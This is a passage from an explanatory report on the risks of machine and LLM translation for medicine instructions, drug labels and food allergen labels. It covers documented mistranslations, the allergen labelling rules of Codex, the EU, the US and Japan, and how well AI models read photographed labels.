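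Translation systems omit text because nothing forces them to account for every part of the source. Headings and odd line breaks may make omissions more likely, because the system must work out which fragments belong together.

### The wrong drug or object

Coumadin is a brand of warfarin, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding if its effect is too strong. One phrase Taira and colleagues tested was a warning to patients that their Coumadin level was too high and that they should take no more until a doctor had reviewed the results. A Chinese-speaking volunteer read the translation as "Your soybean level was too high today", followed by advice to stop taking soybean. A patient who followed that advice would have kept taking warfarin.

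Drug names are rare in ordinary text, so a system may break an unfamiliar one into pieces and build a more familiar word from them. The Chinese word for coumarin, the chemical family that gave Coumadin its name, contains the character for "bean", which may explain why Coumadin was translated as "soybean". In Armenian, ibuprofen became "anti-tank missile", but that error is probably less dangerous because nobody would act on it. "Soybean" is more believable because people on Coumadin often get advice about their diet.

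Words for ordinary objects and sensations can be mistranslated too. Besides the feeding tube that became a test tube, Martos and colleagues found a list of effects to expect after surgery in which "changes in sensation" was translated as changes in poetry.

The simplest way to protect drug names is to leave them untranslated. The professional translators who reviewed the output for Wu and colleagues repeatedly objected when a tool translated a medicine's name into Portuguese or Albanian, because they wanted patients to have the English name to identify the medicine at the pharmacy. They raised this objection about ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate.

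Portuguese and Albanian use the Latin alphabet, so the translators were concerned with the name itself, not the script. Keeping the original name matters more when the scripts differ. A reader of Amharic may need the name in Amharic letters to pronounce it, but they also need the original spelling to match it to the box, and a local pharmacist will recognise that spelling.

A traveller who doesn't know that paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug could take a full dose of each, so copying a drug's name from the label isn't always enough. The assistant should give the name exactly as printed and add the active ingredient, or the name the reader is likely to know, in brackets. If the added name isn't on the label, the assistant should say so.

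### Abbreviations, dates and quantities

In a Chinese translation, "You were seen in the ED today" became a visit to the education department. A patient who has just left the emergency department will work out what was meant. "PCP" (primary care physician) is more troublesome because it identifies the doctor to call. Google Translate left it in English in its Portuguese and Albanian translations, and the translators found the ChatGPT-4 and Copilot versions unclear.

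Translating an abbreviation into its equivalent may not help. In one set of instructions, Google Translate replaced an English acronym for a medical condition with the Portuguese one, which patients don't recognise either. ChatGPT-4 added an explanation, which is better.

Words for dates can be ambiguous even when written in full. Google Translate's Albanian version of the instructions about bleeding in pregnancy turned "dates" into appointments, when the word presumably referred to how far along the pregnancy was. In the study by Khoong and colleagues, an eye appointment "for tomorrow" became one for the morning after the Spanish version was translated back into English. Spanish uses *mañana* for both, so the back-translator may have introduced that error, but a Spanish-speaking patient would have faced the same ambiguity.

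Numbers can also be mistranslated dangerously, even though the reader can often match the digits. An expiry date of 03/04/27 means 4 March in the United States and 3 April in most of Europe, so copying it unchanged leaves it ambiguous. Many European labels write two and a half millilitres as "2,5 ml", and losing the comma would make the dose ten times too large. Units matter as much as digits, since translating "teaspoon" as "tablespoon" would triple a dose in US measures.

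A translation can also keep a dose but drop the name of the drug. One clinician had typed doses for ibuprofen, Valium (a muscle relaxant and sedative) and lidocaine patches in one run with almost no punctuation. The Chinese translation omitted the word "Valium" but kept its dose, so right after the ibuprofen dose, the patient would have read an instruction to take 5 mg of something every eight hours. It also turned "inflammation" into "infection". The Spanish translation kept all three drugs but told the patient to plug in the patches and turn them off, instead of wearing them for 12 hours and then removing them for 12.

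### Conditions attached to the wrong clause

Another instruction in the same study was to see a primary care doctor the next day for more medicine, and to seek immediate care for confusion, severe abdominal pain or vomiting. The Chinese version put the symptoms first, so patients who had them were instructed both to see the family doctor for a refill the next day and to seek treatment immediately.

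The Chinese translation includes everything in the original, but it seems to link the emergency symptoms to a routine visit. Chinese normally puts an "if" clause before the action it governs, while this English sentence put it at the end, after two actions joined by "and". The system had to move the clause and probably attached it to the wrong action. The Spanish version, which could keep the English order, was accurate.

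### Errors on printed labels

Pharmacies were using computers to translate labels long before LLMs. In *Accuracy of computer-generated, Spanish-language medicine labels* (2010), Sharif and Tse studied the practice in the Bronx, New York, where 44% of people spoke Spanish. About three-quarters of the 286 pharmacies they surveyed offered labels in Spanish. Nearly 90% of those relied on computers, according to Fox News' *Drug label accuracy getting lost in translation*. The researchers then generated 76 labels with 13 of the 14 programs the pharmacies had named, and half contained an error.

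Pharmacy Times reported that the most common problem was mixing English with Spanish, which affected 43% of the labels. This can be worse than leaving a gap. If a program leaves the English word "once" in a Spanish sentence, the reader may read it as *once*, the Spanish for eleven, and take "once a day" to mean eleven times a day. Reuters' *Drug label accuracy lost in translation* (2010) adds that "by mouth" came out as "by the little" and "two times" as "two kiss". Both look like misspellings in the stored Spanish (*poca* for *boca*, and a form of *besar* for *veces*), which would repeat on every label that used the phrase. Nearly all the pharmacies said that pharmacists checked the labels, but most of these pharmacies had no pharmacist fluent in Spanish.

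At least one patient reportedly acted on the "once" error. ABC7 Chicago's *Computer-translated Rx labels often have errors* (2010) describes a Spanish-speaking man who was supposed to take two blood-pressure medicines once a day but took 11. A US government summary of the study confirms the mistranslation but doesn't mention the man, so his case is less certain than the mistranslation itself.

Gaps in these programs could also affect doses. An article on PSNet, the US government's patient-safety website, mentions an earlier survey in the Bronx in which one pharmacy chain's program couldn't translate "dropperful", which gives the amount of medicine, or "for thirty days", which gives the length of treatment.

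The best-documented injuries come from people misreading a label without using translation software. *Errors in handling and manufacturing of orthopaedic implants* (Fakler, Robinson and colleagues, 2007) describes a Berlin hospital that had begun using an American knee implant sold in two versions, one for use with bone cement and one without. The English packaging of the cemented version read "non-modular cemented". Staff took this to mean "non-cemented" and put the parts on the wrong shelf.

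Between May 2006 and March 2007, surgeons implanted the parts without cement in 47 consecutive patients. By the time Fakler and colleagues wrote, 30 of them had needed another operation, four more were waiting for one, and the other 13 had reported no complaints. The account relies on German newspaper reports and also lists other causes. The manufacturer's representative attended operations and didn't catch the error, and nobody noticed that the part had the smooth surface of the cemented version.

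In "non-modular cemented", "non" applies only to "modular", but the staff applied it to "cemented". The manufacturer had put German instructions inside the box, but the staff sorted the boxes by the English text on the outside, so a correct German text wouldn't necessarily have prevented the mistake. A label reading "use only with cement" would have been harder to misread in either language.

An error in a printed translation can also lead to a recall. In July 2001 the US Food and Drug Administration posted a company's notice titled *Error on Spanish Label Prompts Infant Formula Recall*. The product was probably Nutramigen, because *Mead Johnson*, a trade report in The Tan Sheet, describes a "field correction" of Nutramigen labels that July. The manufacturer planned newspaper advertisements to alert Spanish speakers. Neither source mentions an injury or quotes the faulty Spanish.

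### Which English wording raises the risk

Single examples show that an error is possible, but not which features of a text make errors more likely. Khoong and colleagues investigated those features with a regression, which estimates how strongly each one is associated with errors while holding the others constant, and gives the result as an odds ratio.

When translating into Chinese, Google Translate made errors in 18 of the 44 sentences with a spelling or grammar problem and in 107 of the other 603. The odds of an error, which are the number of wrong translations divided by the number of right ones, were 18/26 (0.69) for the first group and 107/496 (0.22) for the second. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.2, which falls to 2.6 after adjusting for other features of the sentences.

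The 2.6 is an odds ratio, so it doesn't mean that errors were 2.6 times as common. Before adjustment, Google Translate got 41% of the flawed sentences wrong and 18% of the rest, so the error rate was 2.3 times as high. An odds ratio and a ratio of error rates are nearly equal when errors are rare.

These are the associations that remained statistically significant after adjustment:

| Feature of the English | Outcome | Language | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
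|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling or grammar problem | Inaccurate | Spanish | 2.6 | 1.1 to 5.8 |
| Spelling or grammar problem | Inaccurate | Chinese | 2.6 | 1.3 to 5.0 |
| Spelling or grammar problem | Potentially harmful | Chinese | 3.1 | 1.4 to 7.2 |
| Reading level above eighth grade | Potentially harmful | Spanish | 4.0 | 1.2 to 13.5 |
| Follow-up instruction | Potentially harmful | Spanish | 3.5 | 1.2 to 10.2 |
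| Medical terminology | Potentially harmful | Chinese | 2.4 | 1.2 to 4.9 |
| Colloquial English | Potentially harmful | Chinese | 5.9 | 1.4 to 24.7 |

The result for spelling and grammar is the most convincing because it appears in both languages. The largest ratio, for colloquial English, is much less reliable because it comes from only ten sentences, four of which had potentially harmful Chinese translations. One of the ten contained "if you pass out", which became "if you pass" in Chinese and "if it happens outside" in Spanish. The Spanish harm figures are based on only 15 harmful sentences.

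The reading level is a Flesch-Kincaid score, which rises with both sentence length and syllables per word. The study therefore links harder text to harm in Spanish, but doesn't show that long sentences alone cause the harm.

The table omits abbreviations and ordinary words with a special medical meaning. In Chinese, 22% of sentences with an abbreviation were translated inaccurately, barely more than the 19% for all sentences. The category probably mixes risky abbreviations, such as "ED", with safe ones, such as "mg". An ordinary word with a special medical meaning caused the "hold" error, but that was the only potentially harmful translation among the 31 sentences with such words, in either language, and a regression that counts errors can't detect a type of error that is rare but could kill someone.

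### Rewriting the source before translating

When a nurse asks an assistant to translate instructions, the assistant can improve the English before translating it. This is probably the easiest safeguard, because the nurse can read and approve the changes. Khoong and colleagues advise clinicians to use careful spelling and grammar and to avoid complicated sentences, colloquial English and jargon such as "fingerstick".

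The examples suggest more specific changes:

| Wording in the source | Clearer wording |
|---|---|
| Hold the kidney medicine | Do not take the kidney medicine |
| If you pass out | If you faint |
| ED | Emergency department |
| An "outpouching" of a blood vessel | A bulge in a blood vessel |
| Several medicines in one sentence | One line for each medicine, with its name, amount and timing |
| A routine visit and emergency symptoms in one sentence | Two sentences, with the symptoms beside the words "go to the emergency department" |

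Explaining a technical term helps only if the explanation uses common words. A clinician added "outpouching" to explain "aortic aneurysm" to a patient. Google Translate translated "aortic aneurysm" correctly but turned "outpouching" into "evacuation" in Spanish and "exudation" in Chinese.

The assistant should ask about an ambiguity rather than resolve it silently. The clinician who wrote about emergency symptoms typed "nausea vomiting", which could mean "nausea or vomiting" or "nausea and vomiting". Correcting "low back stain" to "low back strain" is a much safer guess, but the nurse should still see the change. Numbering the instructions would also help, because a family that can't read English could still see that they received six steps when the English has seven.

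A parent with a foreign label can't approve changes to its wording, so the assistant should translate from the exact text. It can still put each medicine on its own line and use short sentences, but if a phrase has two plausible meanings, it should give both.

Khoong and colleagues didn't rewrite any sentences and translate them again, so their figures don't show how many errors rewriting would prevent. A clinician who makes typing mistakes may also write confusingly in other ways that correcting the spelling won't fix.

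### Errors that LLMs still make

LLMs have made several of the same kinds of error. When Wu and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4 in September 2024, it dropped a word, left the name of a test in English and mistranslated a diagnosis. The dairy study found that ChatGPT-4o still confused two similar Spanish verbs in May 2025.

Jue (2026), an emergency physician at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, described a small experiment with the hospital's interpreter services. Translators tried to work out what machine-translated phrases meant without seeing the English originals. Both ChatGPT and Google Translate had produced nonsensical phrases, and even invented words, in three low-resource languages: Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali. Jue doesn't say how often this happened or which version of ChatGPT the team used.

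None of these LLM examples reverses an instruction or swaps a drug name, which is mildly encouraging, but the tests were too small to rule out rare errors. LLMs make better use of context, which should help with a word like "hold". Context helps less when the source text can be read two ways, as "nausea vomiting" can.

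## What allergen labels promise, and what a literal translation leaves out

An allergic reader can draw the wrong conclusion from a food label even when an assistant has translated every word correctly, because the meaning of a label depends partly on the law of the country it comes from. If an accurate translation doesn't mention sesame, a traveller still doesn't know whether the law required the manufacturer to list it.

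*Jet Lag & Juice Boxes*, a guide for travellers from the American allergy charity FARE, already recommends Google Translate for reading food labels abroad. The evidence about the risks of doing so consists mostly of laws, official guidance and a few case reports, and it includes no error rates like those available for discharge instructions.

### The parts of a label that matter

The ingredient list names what the manufacturer deliberately put in the food, usually in descending order of weight. Allergens in the list often appear in bold or another colour. Some labels add a "contains" statement that lists the allergens in one line. A precautionary allergen statement, such as "may contain peanuts", refers to traces that could get in by accident, for example from a shared production line.

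The Codex Alimentarius' *General Standard for the Labelling of Pre-packaged Foods* (2026) is the international reference for all of this except the precautionary statement. Codex Alimentarius is a food standards body with 189 members, set up by two United Nations agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization. Governments decide whether to write its standards into law.

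Under the Codex standard, manufacturers must declare each listed allergen by a specified plain name, such as "milk", next to or within the ingredient's own name. For some mixed ingredients that make up less than 5% of the food, they may leave out the components, except for listed allergens. Any "contains" statement must include every declared allergen, even those already in the ingredient list. National authorities choose whether allergens go in the list, the statement or both, so a food without a "contains" statement may still contain allergens.

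An assistant that returns plain text loses the bold type, which matters little if all the words are there. Translating "contains" and "may contain" the same way is worse, because it confuses an ingredient with a possible trace.

Japanese allergen labels can mislead English readers when translated literally. The Consumer Affairs Agency's *加工食品の食物アレルギー表示ハンドブック* (2026), a handbook on allergen labels for food businesses, describes two formats. Normally the allergen follows each ingredient in brackets, as in "mayonnaise (contains egg)". If space is short, the manufacturer can instead end the list with a bracketed statement that literally means "contains wheat, egg and milk in part". The phrase means that some of the ingredients contain these allergens, but an English reader could easily take "in part" for a warning about traces. "Ingredients include wheat, egg and milk" would be a safer translation.

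### Which allergens manufacturers must declare

The UK Food Standards Agency's *Understanding international provision of allergen information* cites a review of anaphylaxis (severe, potentially fatal allergic reactions) covering 41 countries. Foods that caused a large share of a region's cases were more likely to be on the list of allergens that businesses there must disclose by law. This suits residents, but visitors may be allergic to foods that the local list leaves out.

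| Rules | Allergens that manufacturers must declare | Language | "May contain" notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Wheat, rye, barley, crustaceans, egg, fish, peanut, milk, sesame, almond, cashew, hazelnut, pecan, pistachio, walnut; sulphites from 10 mg/kg | One acceptable to the intended consumer | Guidelines adopted in July 2026 |
| EU | 14 groups: cereals containing gluten, crustaceans, egg, fish, peanut, soy, milk, tree nuts, celery, mustard, sesame, lupin, molluscs; sulphites above 10 mg/kg | One that consumers in the country of sale easily understand | Voluntary |
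| UK | The same 14 groups | English | Voluntary |
| US | Milk, egg, fish, crustaceans, tree nuts, peanut, wheat, soy, sesame | English, with limited exceptions | Voluntary |
| Japan | Shrimp, crab, cashew, walnut, wheat, buckwheat, egg, milk, peanut | Japanese | "May contain" wording banned; factual notices allowed |

FARE's *Traveling to the UK With Food Allergies* lists the 14 allergen groups that manufacturers must highlight in the ingredient list. The guide dates from 2016, but the Japanese handbook's April 2026 international comparison still shows the same groups for the EU.

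Several of these rules have changed recently. Codex revised its allergen list in December 2024 and now leaves soy, oats, buckwheat, celery, lupin, mustard and three tree nuts to each country's judgement. The US Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance in January 2025 and, according to FARRP, a food-allergy research programme at the University of Nebraska, now counts nine tree nuts as major allergens: almond, Brazil nut, cashew, hazelnut, macadamia, pecan, pine nut, pistachio and walnut. The Japanese handbook still has an older American list that includes coconut and chestnut. A current official document can therefore be out of date about another country's rules, and so can an assistant that learned them from old text.

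Japan changed its allergen lists on 1 April 2026. According to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *食品表示基準についての改正内容（アレルゲン）について* (2026), cashew moved from the recommended list to the mandatory one, and pistachio joined the recommended list. The recommended list now has 20 allergens, including almond, sesame, soy, salmon, mackerel and gelatin.

All of these rules serve people who read the local language. Japanese law requires allergen information on imported food to be in Japanese, even if the package already gives it in full in English. Codex lets importers add a supplementary label, which must fully and accurately reflect the original. An imported snack may therefore carry two labels that flag different allergens. A Japanese sticker on European chocolate, for instance, doesn't have to flag soy as an allergen, but the European label underneath must. The assistant should translate both labels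 if the traveller can see them.

### Undeclared allergens

If a Japanese manufacturer sprinkles sesame seeds on a cracker, the label will normally list sesame as an ingredient. The danger is sesame in mixed ingredients and additives, which only an allergen declaration would reveal. Japan recommends declaring sesame but doesn't require it, so a missing declaration could mean that the food has no sesame or that the manufacturer chose not to mention it.

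For this reason the Consumer Affairs Agency encourages manufacturers to print a line stating how many allergens they checked for, such as "Allergens (29 items covered)", meaning the nine mandatory and 20 recommended ones. The absence of sesame from the list is informative if this line reads "29 items", but not if it reads "9 mandatory items". An assistant summarising the label might well cut the line because it looks like boilerplate. Older packs may still refer to 28 items, since only eight allergens were mandatory before April 2026. Those 28 include cashew but not pistachio.

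A correctly translated allergen name can also cover less than the reader expects. In Japan, "milk" as a declared allergen means cow's milk and leaves out goat's and sheep's milk, which the US guidance includes. Gluten from wheat, barley or rye can trigger coeliac disease, but "wheat" leaves out barley and rye, so someone with the disease can't rely on a Japanese allergen statement. The handbook warns importers that a Western "gluten-free" claim doesn't meet the Japanese standard for wheat. "Shrimp" includes lobster but leaves out krill, a crustacean that labels in Europe would have to declare.

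There is also a minimum amount. Japanese manufacturers don't have to declare an allergen if the finished food contains less than a few micrograms of its protein per gram. The handbook works through an example with beef (a recommended allergen) in a frozen croquette. The breadcrumbs make up 17.5% of the croquette, shortening makes up 2.7% of the breadcrumbs, beef fat makes up 8.7% of the shortening, and protein makes up 0.2% of the beef fat:

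0.175 × 0.027 × 0.087 × 0.002 ≈ 0.00000082, or 0.82 micrograms per gram

That is below the threshold, so the label doesn't need to mention beef. The same threshold applies to peanuts. A 50-gram snack with 5 micrograms of peanut protein per gram, for instance, would contain a quarter of a milligram. The agency considers a reaction extremely unlikely below the threshold, but a traveller would be wrong to read "no peanuts declared" as "no peanut protein at all".

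Even a claim that the manufacturer left an allergen out needs careful translation. In Japan, "peanuts not used" means that the manufacturer has checked its production records and added no peanuts. An assistant that translated this as "peanut-free" because it sounds more natural in English would give the reader a stronger assurance than the manufacturer did.

Some foods have no allergen label. Japan's allergen labelling rules don't apply to food sold loose or served in restaurants, and they exempt alcoholic drinks. The EU requires businesses to give information about its 14 allergens for loose food too, but many member states let staff give it aloud.

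### Missing "may contain" notices

Precautionary statements were voluntary in all 18 countries that the Food Standards Agency studied, including the US, Canada, Germany and the UK. When a label has no such statement, the reader can't tell whether the company assessed the risk and found none worth mentioning or simply never prints these statements.

Codex adopted guidelines in July 2026 (*Codex Committee on Food Labelling (CCFL)*) to make the notices more consistent. Leprêtre (2026), a food-law specialist who reported on the negotiations, writes that the guidelines aim to reduce the overuse of "may contain". Under them, manufacturers should print a notice only if they have assessed the risk and can't control it adequately by other means.

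The test uses a reference dose, which is an amount of allergen chosen by experts for assessing risk, and the amount of the food that someone would reasonably eat at one sitting. Dividing one by the other gives the action level:

action level (mg per kg) = reference dose (mg) ÷ amount eaten (kg)

The reference dose for gluten is 4 mg, according to the Celiac Disease Foundation (2026). The action level is 4 ÷ 0.2 = 20 mg per kg for a food people typically eat 200 grams of, and 80 mg per kg for a 50-gram snack. Manufacturers shouldn't print a notice if the gluten content is at or below the action level, as the Kerry Health and Nutrition Institute's *Industry and Nutrition News* explains.

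So even where manufacturers follow the guidelines, food without a notice can still contain traces of an allergen. A 50-gram snack with 60 mg of stray gluten per kg would contain 3 mg, which is below the reference dose, so it would carry no notice. It still couldn't be labelled "gluten-free", which requires less than 20 mg per kg.

Few labels in shops can reflect the new guidelines yet, because governments first have to adopt them. FAO's *CCFL49 / Spirit of cooperation and respect* reports that delegates insisted on training to accompany the guidelines. For some years, travellers will probably find labels that follow the guidelines beside labels that don't, with no way to tell them apart from the wording.

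Japanese law forbids manufacturers from writing that an allergen "may be present", because that only states a possibility. If they can't rule out contamination despite thorough precautions, the Consumer Affairs Agency recommends a factual notice, such as "This factory also makes products containing peanuts". They don't need to print one if contamination is rare and slight.

Some of these factual notices hardly look like warnings when translated into English. The handbook's model notices include statements that the fish in the product eat shrimp, that crabs live inside the clams, and that the fishing method also catches crabs. All three are there for people with shellfish allergies, and a literal translation should come with a note explaining that.

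Allergic consumers find these notices hard to judge even in their own language. An announcement of the Codex guidelines carried by ZHAW, a Swiss university, attributes this to inconsistent use between products and countries. Translation adds another problem. Japanese law allows a label to say "made on a line that also handles peanuts" but not "may contain peanuts", so the first wording can't signal a lower risk. A reader used to American or British labels may still take a literal translation of it as the milder warning.

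### Derivatives and ambiguous names

Casein is a milk protein, and many people with a milk allergy don't know the name. Codex rules require the manufacturer to put "milk" beside it. Japanese rules allow an exception when several ingredients contain the same allergen, in which case the manufacturer may declare it only once. In the handbook's model label for corn soup, "contains milk" appears after the cream but not after the sodium caseinate further down.

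That exception contributed to a case of anaphylaxis in Japan. A shopper with a milk allergy bought a supermarket bavarois, a cream dessert, after checking the ingredients. The label listed lactose, which the shopper could tolerate and apparently took to be the only ingredient from milk. But the vegetable oil in the dessert contained sodium caseinate, which also comes from milk. The manufacturer hadn't broken the rules, because listing "lactose" counted as declaring milk.

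If 乳糖 (lactose) is the only mention of milk on a Japanese label, a correct English translation would make the label more dangerous. The Japanese word literally means "milk sugar", and it can serve as a milk declaration because it contains the character for milk. The English word "lactose" doesn't contain the word "milk", so the translation loses that declaration. The assistant should add that the Japanese word declares milk and that other ingredients may contain milk too.

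The character 乳 also causes false alarms. It appears in 乳化剤 (emulsifier) and 乳酸 (lactic acid), neither of which counts as a declaration of milk. A traveller who has learned to look for 乳 will reject some safe foods. In English, "cocoa butter" and "coconut milk" are similarly misleading.

When fish sauce is made from an unsorted catch, the manufacturer can't know which species went in, so the law lets it write "fish sauce (seafood)" instead of declaring shrimp and crab. The word "seafood" warns people with a crustacean allergy that the sauce may contain either one, but it looks redundant in English, so an assistant that tidies up repetition might delete it.

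Even peanuts can have more than one name in the same language. Japanese labels usually list them as 落花生 or ピーナッツ, but another common name is *nankinmame*, literally "Nanjing bean". In Spanish they are *cacahuetes* in Spain, *cacahuates* in Mexico and *maní* in much of South America. Current systems can probably recognize all of these names, but a traveller who searches a label for the one word in a phrasebook may not know the others.

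Spanish *nuez* is harder to translate because its meaning varies by country. In Spain it usually means a walnut, and the general word for nuts on labels is *frutos secos* or *frutos de cáscara*. In Mexico it usually means a pecan, and a walnut is *nuez de Castilla*. It also appears in other names, such as *nuez de Brasil* (Brazil nut) and *nuez moscada* (nutmeg). The Codex Alimentarius standard requires separate names for pecan and walnut in English, but that doesn't settle what *nuez* means on a Spanish-language label.

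Confusing walnuts with pecans is less dangerous for a person with a walnut allergy if they already avoid both. Avoiding both is wise because some people with a walnut allergy also react to pecans, and the Japanese handbook recommends a warning on foods with pecans for this reason. Translating *nueces* as "walnuts" would be a more serious mistake if the manufacturer was using the word loosely for nuts in general, since someone allergic to cashews might then eat the food. The assistant can use the manufacturer's address on the label to work out the likely meaning, but it should still show the original word. If the country is unclear, it should give both meanings.

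### Recalls and reactions

Translation mistakes lead to recalls. The Japanese handbook's list of real causes of allergen-labelling recalls includes imported products whose allergen declarations were lost through a translation error. The handbook doesn't name or count the products, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how common it is. The 2001 infant formula recall in the US also involved a faulty translation, but the notice doesn't describe it as an allergen error.

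Reactions in which language played a part are even harder to find. The Food Standards Agency found no systematic long-term records, in the UK or elsewhere, of hospital admissions or deaths from allergic reactions to food sold without packaging. It also found that countries define and record anaphylaxis differently. Records that don't reliably capture reactions are unlikely to show whether the patient misread a foreign label, so the lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that language-related reactions are rare.

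The best-described cases in the Japanese handbook involve people who were apparently reading their own language. Besides the bavarois, the handbook describes a "100% rice flour bread" that caused anaphylaxis because it contained wheat gluten. The customer had checked that wheat wasn't among the ingredients, but the baker hadn't realised that gluten comes from wheat, and no translator could have discovered that mistake from the label.

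In another case, a grandmother who knew about her grandson's egg allergy gave him an individually wrapped snack. The wrapper had no allergen information, but the large bag the snack came in listed egg white. About half an hour later the boy was coughing and his lips were swollen. A traveller offered a single wrapped sweet faces the same problem, because even an accurate translation of the wrapper would not show which allergens the sweet contains.

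Codex's labelling committee agreed on a partial fix in May 2026. According to Leprêtre, the outer pack must carry the required information unless that information is readily legible on at least one of each type of item inside. This helps the buyer of the bag but not someone who is handed a single piece from it.

### A snack label, line by line

Suppose a traveller with a peanut allergy buys a chocolate snack in Japan. The label below combines the handbook's model ingredient list for such a snack with its model notices about shared production lines and about which allergens the label covers.

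| Text on the label, in English | What it states | What the traveller can't infer from it |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat flour, sugar, whole milk powder, cocoa mass, cocoa butter, sweetened condensed milk, malt extract, salt | These are ingredients. None of them is peanut. | That the food has no peanut traces |
| Vegetable oil, shortening | The snack contains fats that the label doesn't identify. | That peanut oil is impossible, although peanut protein above the threshold would need declaring |
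| Emulsifier (from soy and egg) | The emulsifier comes from soy and egg. | That it contains peanut, because soy is a different legume |
| Flavouring, raising agent | The snack contains these additives. | Where the flavouring comes from, although one that contained peanut itself would need a declaration |
| The production line for this product also makes products that use peanuts | The snack shares a line with peanut products. | That this particular pack contains peanut, or that the risk is lower than with "may contain" |
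| Allergens covered: the 9 mandatory items | The manufacturer checked for the nine, which include peanut. | Whether the snack contains undeclared sesame, almond or other recommended allergens |

Shortening in chocolate snacks is mostly palm oil, but Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency warns manufacturers that imported products sometimes use peanut oil. Because Japan requires peanut to be declared, a label that doesn't list it is real evidence that the manufacturer didn't use peanut in a form with much protein left. For an allergen whose declaration is only recommended, such as almond, a missing declaration would be much weaker evidence.

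The notice about the production line matters most for this traveller. The handbook explains that chocolate is a particular problem because it is so fatty that manufacturers flush the lines with more chocolate instead of cleaning them with water. After a batch with peanuts, small amounts of peanut residue can end up in the plain chocolate for a while, and the amount falls as production continues. Two packs with identical labels can therefore contain different amounts of peanut, so eating one safely doesn't show that the next is safe.

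To translate the label accurately and usefully, the assistant should say that peanuts aren't in the ingredient list, translate the notice exactly, and explain that Japanese manufacturers use such notices where manufacturers elsewhere would write "may contain". It should make clear that this explanation is its own, not text printed on the pack. A traveller whose doctor has advised avoiding foods with "may contain" warnings should avoid this snack too.

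If the notice weren't there, the traveller still couldn't tell whether the food might contain traces of peanut. The manufacturer might have a separate line for peanut products, might have judged contamination to be rare and slight, or might have neglected to print a notice that the agency only recommends. The traveller could ask the manufacturer what else it makes on the same line, a question the handbook tells manufacturers to expect, and an assistant could write it in Japanese.

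The meaning of a missing allergen declaration also depends on the country. The handbook's April 2026 comparison lists allergen declarations in China as only recommended, even for peanuts. If a Chinese snack had the same ingredient list and no allergen declaration, the traveller would have less reason to trust the unidentified vegetable oil and shortening, even though the English translation could be identical.

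## Translating from a photograph, and when to ask for one

The traveller with the Japanese snack would probably photograph the label rather than type it out. The assistant then has to read the characters, work out which lines belong together, use the rest of the picture to resolve ambiguous words, and translate. Older apps ran a text-recognition program and passed its output to a translator. Current multimodal models (LLMs that accept images) do all of this together, so a reader who gets a wrong answer can't tell which step failed.

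### Reading the characters

Small print often gets lost because the AI service shrinks the photo before it reaches the model. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) tested seven models on random five-character codes, printed at ten sizes on plain images, and found the letter height at which each model read half of the codes correctly. On images about as large as a 12-megapixel phone photo, that height was 6.5 pixels for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 7.5 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

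Whether a label clears that bar depends on how close the camera is:

letter height in pixels = letter height in mm × photo width in pixels ÷ width of the scene in mm

Suppose the photo is 4,000 pixels wide and shows 40 cm of kitchen counter with a medicine bottle in the middle. Capitals 1 mm tall are then 10 pixels tall (4,000 pixels ÷ 400 mm), not far above the height at which the models got half of the codes wrong. If the reader moves in until the frame covers 10 cm, the same capitals are 40 pixels tall. The test codes were flat, sharp and black on white, so letters on a real label need more pixels than the codes did.

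An AI service may reject a very large photo, which the user will at least notice. OpenAI's default setting rejected images above roughly 31 megapixels for the two models tested, and many phones can take larger ones.

AI models make more mistakes with poor photos, even when people can still make out the product. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 1,859 photos of household products taken by blind and low-vision people in *It's trained by non-disabled people*. GPT-4.1 correctly identified the product, brand and variety in 98.5% of the clear photos, but in only 74.9% of those with problems such as blur, rotation or cropping. When photos were both blurred and rotated, its accuracy was 57.3%.

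Curved labels made almost no difference in that test, but the models mostly needed only the large print on the front. Directions that wrap around a bottle are harder, because no single photo shows all of them and the letters near the edge look squashed. One blind participant said AI tools wouldn't read all the instructions on eye-drop bottles.

A price sticker or a fold can also hide part of a word. According to *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025), leading models did far worse on text that was cut or overlapped but still easy for people to read, in both Chinese characters and alphabetic scripts.

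The label's script also affects accuracy. Assiri, Alahmadi and colleagues (2025), in *Extract Nutritional Information from Bilingual Food Labels Using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4V and Gemini on 294 labels printed in English and Arabic. The models extracted the nutrition tables more accurately in English than in Arabic. The researchers excluded ingredient lists and illegible images, so the study provides little evidence of how well the models would find an allergen in a bad photo.

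A bilingual label offers a check, because the amounts should match in both languages. If the assistant reads 1.5 g in the English and 15 g in the Arabic, either it has misread one of them or the manufacturer has made a mistake.

### Keeping the right words together

The text on a label is usually split into parts, such as columns, boxes and a table of doses by weight, and the assistant has to match each number and warning to the right item. If it reads the wrong row of the table on a child's fever syrup, it can give the parent a dose that is printed on the label but meant for a heavier child.

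*Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (Jayaraman, 2026) documents this kind of error in a small system that ran entirely on a phone. The test used 49 photos of 15 invented prescriptions. To correct the model's numbers, the system looked for a frequency and a duration within 50 characters of each drug's name, a range that sometimes reached into another drug's line. It cut a course of cetirizine, an allergy medicine, from five days to three because it picked up an antibiotic's duration. It also changed atorvastatin from once a day to twice because a nearby line listed metformin, a twice-daily medicine.

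This correction step introduced seven of the eight dosing errors that Jayaraman found on correctly named drugs across three versions of the system. Each wrong number was on the prescription, so checking that every number in the output appears in the source wouldn't have caught the errors.

Large models can also get the layout wrong. In *VISTA-Bench*, Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a test of image translation by having GPT-5.6 Sol read the text in each image and group it into blocks. Human annotators then corrected the text or the grouping in an average of 42.7% of images across ten languages. Some of those corrections were surely trivial, but the figure suggests that models are still far from reliable at reading text and layout.

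### Settling a word from the picture

One image in the benchmark shows an English medicine box that reads "TRINOLONE ORAL PASTE" and, below it, "Triamcinolone Acetonide in Dental Paste". If someone typed only "dental paste" and asked for French, they might get *dentifrice*, which means toothpaste. The box makes the meaning clear, since it names a steroid as the active ingredient and gives a quantity of only 5 grams. The benchmark accepts *pâte dentaire* and treats toothpaste as an error.

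A photo can also help with the Spanish word *nuez*, since the packet may show a drawing of a pecan as well as the manufacturer's address. But drawings are weaker evidence than text, because they advertise a flavour and don't rule out other nuts. If the assistant relies on a drawing, it should tell the reader.

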